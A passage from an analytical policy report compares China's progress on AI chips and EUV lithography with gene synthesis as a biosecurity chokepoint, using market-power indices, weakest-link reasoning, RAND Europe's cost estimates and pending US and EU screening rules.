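People who think the restrictions work can point to how little Huawei is likely to close the gap with Nvidia by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei produces 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That seems too strong, because on Epoch AI's figures a hundredfold increase from 2026 would give 88 million H100-equivalents, close to Nvidia's expected output for 2028.

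The argument that denial only delays China rests on the growth of China's own chip industry. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028, partly because it can't buy enough foreign computing power. DeepSeek's engineers improve Huawei's software as they use it, which makes the chips more attractive to other developers. So restrictions may have given Huawei customers that would otherwise have stayed with Nvidia. But restrictions didn't create the industry, since China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

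Huawei also plans to get around its lack of EUV by stacking layers of transistors. It reports that its first stacked phone chip has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, although the chips would use more power and cost more to make. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining two layers. But stacking large, hot AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips, and Huawei doesn't plan to do it until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

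Much of the disagreement is about what denying China EUV tools is supposed to achieve. The evidence so far is favourable if the aim is to keep China's share of the world's computing power small. But denial can only delay China in getting enough computing power to train a particular kind of model, because Huawei's output in 2030 would be 14 to 20 times its current level in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario.

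China also trails by much less in AI chips than in EUV scanners. TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2019. If China's own EUV project reaches that stage between 2032 and 2035, it will be 13 to 16 years behind TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI chips are only three to four years behind Nvidia's.

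## Does a large share of gene synthesis give control over who obtains it?

A large share of gene synthesis does not by itself give control over who obtains it. The largest companies would have some power over price if they acted together, and their screening probably deters some would-be misusers. But they have almost no power to deny DNA to a buyer who needs only a little, because that buyer can turn to any of the remaining sellers. A law that bound every seller could control access better than market share can, but neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have adopted one by December 2026.

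### Power over price

Economists measure power over price with the Lerner index, L, which is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, as a fraction of the price. In 1981 William Landes and Richard Posner published a formula for L when a dominant firm, or a group acting as one, faces a competitive fringe:

L = s / (e + (1 − s) × f)

Here s is the group's market share and e is the elasticity of demand, as in Cournot's model. The term f is the elasticity of fringe supply, the percentage by which the smaller firms raise their output when the price rises by 1 percent.

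In a market of 100 units where the group sells 80, with e = 1 and f = 5, a 1 percent price rise reduces total purchases by one unit. The fringe, which was selling 20 units, raises its output by 5 percent, or one unit. The group therefore loses two of its 80 units, or 2.5 percent. A profit-maximising seller sets L at 1 divided by this percentage, or 0.4.

The same steps give these results for other shares and other values of f:

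| Group's share | L if the fringe is slow to expand (f = 1) | L if f = 5 | L if the fringe expands easily (f = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 72.4% | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An L of 0.4 means a price 67 percent above the cost of the last unit, and an L of 0.13 means a price 15 percent above it. The monopolist's score of 1 is a limiting case. If e stayed at 1 however high the price went, a monopolist would lose no revenue by raising the price and would keep raising it. In practice, customers start to stop buying or to bargain, as TSMC bargains with ASML.

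Nobody has published an estimate of f for gene synthesis. It is probably high for ordinary genes, since a small provider can buy standard equipment and hire more staff, and lower for long or difficult sequences. The formula also assumes that the group sets one price, but the largest gene companies compete with each other. A single company with 14.6 percent of the market, the highest recent estimate for any provider, would have an L of only 0.03 at f = 5. Carlson's view that providers often sold DNA below cost also suggests that they had little power to raise prices.

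Weak power over price also limits how strictly a provider can afford to screen orders. RAND Europe's model of screening in the EU assumes that checking a flagged order costs €100, although some companies told RAND Europe that a customer check costs them only $20. A gene of 1,000 nucleotides sells for €100 to €300, so one €100 review could use up everything the provider earned on the order. Reviewing one order in a hundred would add an average of only €1 per order, but reviewing one in five would add €20, which the provider would have to recover from customers who could go elsewhere. Zakaria and colleagues describe the result as a free-rider problem, in which companies that screen little can offer lower prices and faster delivery while others pay for the protection.

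### Power to deny

Electricity regulators have a better test for the power to deny. Power companies can store little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment, and a generator can hold out for a very high price whenever the others can't cover demand without it. Such a generator is pivotal, and one test for this uses a ratio called the residual supply index:

Residual supply index = (total capacity − the supplier's capacity) / demand

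A supplier is pivotal if the index is below 1. Suppose a town has three power plants with capacities of 60, 30 and 20 megawatts. On a winter evening it needs 100 megawatts. Without the smallest plant, the other two can supply only 90, so even that plant, with 18 percent of capacity, is pivotal. At night the town needs 45 megawatts, and the two smaller plants can supply 50, so not even the largest is pivotal. Only demand has changed, since the market shares are the same at both times.

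For EUV scanners the index is zero at any level of demand, because no capacity remains without ASML. For gene synthesis it depends on how much the buyer wants. By Carlson's rough estimate, the world bought about 1 billion bases of genes in 2014, or about a million genes of 1,000 bases each:

| Share of output held by companies that refuse the buyer | Genes a year that other companies could make |
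|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 |
| 95% | 50,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

If companies with 80 percent of the volume refused a buyer who wanted one gene, the index would be 200,000. The group would need more than 99.9999 percent of world output to be pivotal for that order. With 80 percent, it would be pivotal for a drug company that wanted 300,000 genes a year, but biosecurity specialists worry least about large, well-known customers of that kind.

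The remaining companies already have customers for those 200,000 genes, so they would have to make extra genes or delay another customer's order. That would be difficult for an order of 100,000 genes but trivial for an order of five. The 2014 volume is also out of date. Twist alone shipped about 938,000 genes in 2025, so the companies outside any given group probably have more capacity today.

A supplier's control over who obtains DNA depends on what it makes as well as how much it sells. If only two companies could make DNA of a certain length, buyers would depend on one whenever the other was fully booked, even if both had small shares of all gene sales. A specialist such as Ansa Biotechnologies might therefore have more power to stop a buyer from getting its longest products than GenScript has to stop one from getting an ordinary gene. The buyer could still order shorter pieces if it had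 the skill to use them.

Buyers' needs also make refusing a sale less effective in gene synthesis than in EUV lithography. A chipmaker needs many scanners, and needs ASML's parts and engineers for years afterwards, so a refusal remains effective without any further decision. A DNA buyer may need only one order. RAND Europe points out that genetic information is highly replicable, and a laboratory that has a gene can usually copy it. To keep DNA from a buyer, suppliers therefore have to block every attempt to obtain it.

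### Many members, many decisions

The calculations so far treat the refusing companies as one decision-maker, but the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) make their decisions separately. Each screens its own orders against its own database, and its own staff decide how to handle a match. Adding up the members' market shares therefore overstates their joint power to deny a buyer, even if the total really is 80 percent.

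At most about 19 members appear to make genes. Suppose each would refuse a particular doubtful order with 90 percent probability. If one office decided for all of them, the buyer would fail 90 percent of the time. If all 19 decided independently and the buyer approached every one, the buyer would fail only 14 percent of the time (0.9^19). The true figure is between these two, because members follow a common protocol and will often react to an order in the same way.

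Members also have few ways to act on each other's refusals. Providers told RAND Europe that they knew of no established way to report a worrying order to authorities outside the consortium. They had contacts in Britain and the United States but none for the EU, and they did not hear what happened after a report. In a published test of provider screening, 12 of the 13 consortium members in the sample shipped orders they were expected to stop, according to Zakaria and colleagues.

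Several projects aim to make these decisions more consistent. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, set up by IBBIS, assesses which sequences should count as dangerous so that companies can flag the same ones. An international screening standard, ISO 20688-2, appeared in 2024, though no country has to adopt it. Zakaria and colleagues also cite proposals for a legal safe harbour that would let companies share information about suspicious orders.

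A common list would make it less likely that one member accepts an order another refuses. It would help less with customer checks, which depend on judging whether the buyer and purpose are plausible. Every company would also share the list's gaps, so the list would need frequent testing.

### The weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a useful way to think about such cases in 1983. He imagined a low-lying island on which each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall along his own plot. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the island is only as safe as its least careful owner makes it. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link case and set it against two others:

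| Rule | Protection depends on | Hirshleifer's case applied to DNA sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | Everyone's effort added together | A buyer who picks one seller at random and gives up if refused |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | A buyer who keeps looking until a seller accepts |
| Best shot | The highest effort | One company's detection is enough to stop the buyer everywhere |

With a single seller, as in EUV, the three rules give the same answer because the strictest seller is also the least strict. With hundreds of sellers, the answers differ greatly. If companies that fill 80 percent of orders refuse a buyer, a single attempt with a seller chosen at random in proportion to sales will fail 80 percent of the time. But a buyer who can find and use the remaining sellers can still get the order filled.

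On Hirshleifer's island, each owner has a strong reason to match the neighbours' walls, because his own land floods if his stretch is too low. Hirshleifer therefore expected people to under-provide protection less in the weakest-link case than in the ordinary one. The DNA market lacks this incentive. A provider that skips screening saves money immediately, while the harm from a misused order would mostly fall on other people. Only liability, reputation or law could give that provider a similar reason to screen.

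The best-shot row describes a market that doesn't exist yet, in which each provider reports what it discovers to every other provider or the police. Moving towards such a market would give large companies more influence over who obtains synthesized genes than any increase in their market share would, because they see the most orders.

### Power to deter

A group that can't prevent a buyer from obtaining synthetic genes may still deter some buyers. Some people will give up after a refusal, and others won't order if they expect to attract attention. The amount of protection depends on how many times a buyer is willing to try.

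Suppose that each attempt fails with probability c, independently of the others. Five attempts all fail with probability c⁵:

| Chance that one attempt fails (c) | Chance that five attempts all fail | Gain from one more percentage point of c |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | about 0.3 points |
| 80% | 33% | about 2 points |
| 90% | 59% | about 3.3 points |
| 95% | 77% | about 4.1 points |
| 99% | 95% | about 4.8 points |

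Raising c from zero to 50 percent adds only 3 points of protection against this buyer, while raising it from 90 to 100 percent adds 41. Against a buyer who makes a single attempt, each extra point of c adds one point of protection. It adds more than one point once c passes 50 percent if the buyer makes two attempts, or 58 percent if the buyer makes three. In IFP's model of an attacker, the benefits begin to climb at close to these levels.

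Coverage differs from c because a company that screens can still miss a dangerous order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They include having more than 80 percent of companies screen and 90 percent of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 percent of companies screened, 90 percent of those caught a given order, and a buyer picked companies at random, c would be 0.72. All five attempts would then fail only 19 percent of the time.

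The goals are still useful. They are minimum targets, and they would stop most people who try once. But they would leave considerable opportunity for a buyer who keeps trying, so they make more sense as a step toward near-complete coverage than as an endpoint.

If attempts are not independent, the buyer's chance of success can be higher or lower than this calculation suggests. If a buyer learns which companies are lax, later attempts succeed more often than earlier ones. If the first refusal leads to a report that ends the buyer's attempts, then with c at 80 percent, a buyer who could otherwise make five attempts would succeed 20 percent of the time instead of 67 percent. Without reporting, c would have to rise to nearly 96 percent to get the same result. Prompt reporting could therefore reduce the buyer's chance of success as much as bringing most of the remaining sellers into the system,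 if somebody acts on the reports.

### What wider coverage is worth

RAND Europe has put money values on wider screening in the EU. Its model compares three policies with current practice over ten years and covers orders of more than 50 base pairs:

| Policy | How it would work | Modelled net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | EU guidance or a code of conduct | €193 million |
| Linked to funding | Holders of EU research grants must use companies that screen | about €1.1 billion |
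| Mandatory | Every provider and professional user must comply | about €4.6 billion |

The mandatory policy produces about four times the net benefit of the funding-linked one and 24 times that of the voluntary one. RAND attributes the large gains to near-universal coverage, which reduces the risk disproportionately, as in the calculation above. Most of the benefit comes from stopping casual misuse and forcing determined people to make more attempts. RAND does not assume that an EU law would close every route.

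The €193 million estimate for voluntary guidance is the closest available estimate of what norms can achieve without law. It covers only what new EU guidance would add, because the baseline already includes the large companies' existing screening. Valuing the consortium itself would require a model that removed all current screening.

RAND also estimates that mandatory screening would avoid €6 of losses for every €1 it cost. Together with the net benefit, this implies costs of about €0.9 billion a year, roughly the size of the EU synthesis market on the estimates RAND cites. Besides screening staff and software, these costs include research that laboratories delay, change, abandon or move abroad because of the checks. RAND considers its assumptions about providers' costs conservative.

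These results deserve some caution because most of the benefit comes from avoiding very rare, very harmful events, so small changes in an assumed probability can move the totals by billions. RAND warns that the results are also sensitive to assumptions about how well screening works and how many companies comply. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for wider screening, supported the study with a gift, although RAND says donors don't determine its conclusions. The ranking of the three policies is more reliable than the amounts because it depends only on the assumption that a legal duty reaches more sellers than advice does.

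### Is gene synthesis a chokepoint?

People who work on biosecurity often call DNA synthesis a chokepoint, a place where a check can affect everything that passes through. Monrad and colleagues consider it an outstanding one for governing biotechnology. Their case does not depend on one company having a monopoly, because every custom sequence must go through some maker before it becomes physical DNA, and there are far fewer makers than laboratories that use the DNA.

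Two facts about large companies strengthen this argument. First, they set norms for other providers. According to RAND Europe, most European practice grew out of the consortium's rules and American and British guidance, which multinational providers also applied in Europe. Second, buyers value them, because a laboratory that loses access to the cheapest and fastest sellers faces higher prices, longer waits and perhaps lower quality. This gives most laboratories a strong reason to cooperate with the checks, even though they could order elsewhere.

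The opposing argument is that risk depends on the least strict seller. Someone with bad intentions needs only one company to accept an order, so the care taken by the best companies doesn't matter. Zakaria and colleagues make this case most fully, writing that overall risk "remains anchored to the least stringent nodes." They also call synthesis a critical chokepoint. The two views are compatible because synthesis can be a chokepoint in the process even though many companies offer it.

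Which argument is stronger depends largely on the buyer. If most would-be misusers are impulsive, poorly informed or afraid of attention, screening by the largest sellers stops many of them. If the main danger is a few patient and skilled people, the companies outside the system matter more than those inside it. RAND's model includes both kinds of buyer. There is very little public evidence on how common each is, because providers rarely publish data on the orders they refuse.

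The weakest-link argument also depends on a buyer being able to find the weakest link. Monrad and colleagues want companies and governments to preserve enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which provider might let an order through. If this worked perfectly, a bad actor would be choosing a provider almost at random, and the large companies' share would matter more. But honest customers and funding agencies need to know which companies meet the rules, and anyone could use a list of those companies to infer which others might not.

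### Can law replace concentration?

A law can set one rule for hundreds of companies, which is part of what a monopoly provides. But a government would have to write the rule, find the sellers, test whether their screening works and punish those that ignore the rule.

The United States has a national policy on synthesis screening, but it covers only some buyers. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026 to replace a 2024 framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, organisations that receive federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that the US standards institute, NIST, has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records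 for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Under the earlier framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will now set the standards and verify the screening systems, while the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers. NIST will also run realistic tests of suppliers and screening systems. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

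Because the policy works through the buyer's funding, it restricts where a university may buy but doesn't require companies to refuse any customer. It doesn't cover private buyers or companies that sell only to them. NTI notes that suppliers with both kinds of customer may choose to screen everyone, but that nothing requires them to.

The United States accounts for an estimated 38 percent of world gene purchases. If federally funded laboratories made half of those purchases, the policy would directly govern roughly 19 percent of the world total. Many large suppliers would meet its requirements to keep that business, but a small company with no American customers could ignore the policy without losing sales.

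In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports three specialists' reactions from an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder and hoped it would push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States and that laboratories can alter DNA without ordering it.

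Gronvall also raised the problem of benchtop machines that laboratories already own. Under the new policy, a newly sold machine may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use. That would give regulators some control after the sale, much as chipmakers' need for servicing does with scanners. Older machines are exempt, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them.

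#### The bills in Congress

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would go further than the White House policy. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 29 January 2026, and it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would apply to every provider that sells to American customers and would set up audits and adversarial tests (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). A foreign company would therefore have to comply or give up the American market.

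The bill has not become law. AIP's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists its introduction in the Senate as the only action. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November NTI was urging Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills still pending when a Congress ends lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

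Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies have a commercial as well as a public interest in such a law, because most large providers already pay for screening and a law would make their cheaper rivals pay too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, among the main risks for screening policy.

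#### The EU Biotech Act

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would make screening compulsory across the EU. The Act consists of two laws. The screening rules are in the regulation, while the directive deals with genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. In June 2026, Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported an agreement among ministers on the directive, which did not cover the screening rules.

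Work on the regulation was slower. A working party of national officials was still going through it in July 2026 and set aside its meetings on 9 and 10 July for the chapter on clinical trials, according to an agenda from the Council of the EU (2026). The regulation cannot become law until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, and they do not appear to have done so by December 2026.

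| Place | Measure | Who would have to act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Issued; full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | All providers selling to American customers | Pending in the Senate |
| EU | Biotech Act, regulation | Providers and professional users | Under negotiation when last reported |
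| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary | In use |

#### What a law could and could not do

If both the American bill and the EU regulation passed, they could affect sellers well outside the United States and the EU. Hopkins argues that American rules on market access may spread screening around the world through economic incentives, without a treaty. A company that sells in both the United States and India may find it simpler to screen every order than to run two systems. RAND Europe estimates that wider international uptake would raise the net benefits of a mandatory EU policy by about 50 percent, from €4.6 billion to about €6.9 billion a year.

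The effect would be weakest where denying access matters most. Most companies that depend on American and European customers are larger firms, and many of them already screen. Companies that sell only in their own region lack this incentive, and China and India together have at least 108 makers of custom DNA or RNA. Governments there would have to adopt their own rules. Many smaller producers in poorer countries would also need cheap tools and simple instructions, and Zakaria and colleagues recommend that they start with basic checks and add more demanding ones over time.

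Enforcement would also be harder than for scanners. A tube of DNA fits in an envelope, and a customs officer can't tell its sequence by looking at it. A screening law would therefore depend on companies' records, surprise tests and penalties, as money laundering rules for banks do. Those rules make laundering harder and riskier but still possible. If a DNA law worked as well, governments would still have far less control over a single gene than the Netherlands has over a single scanner.
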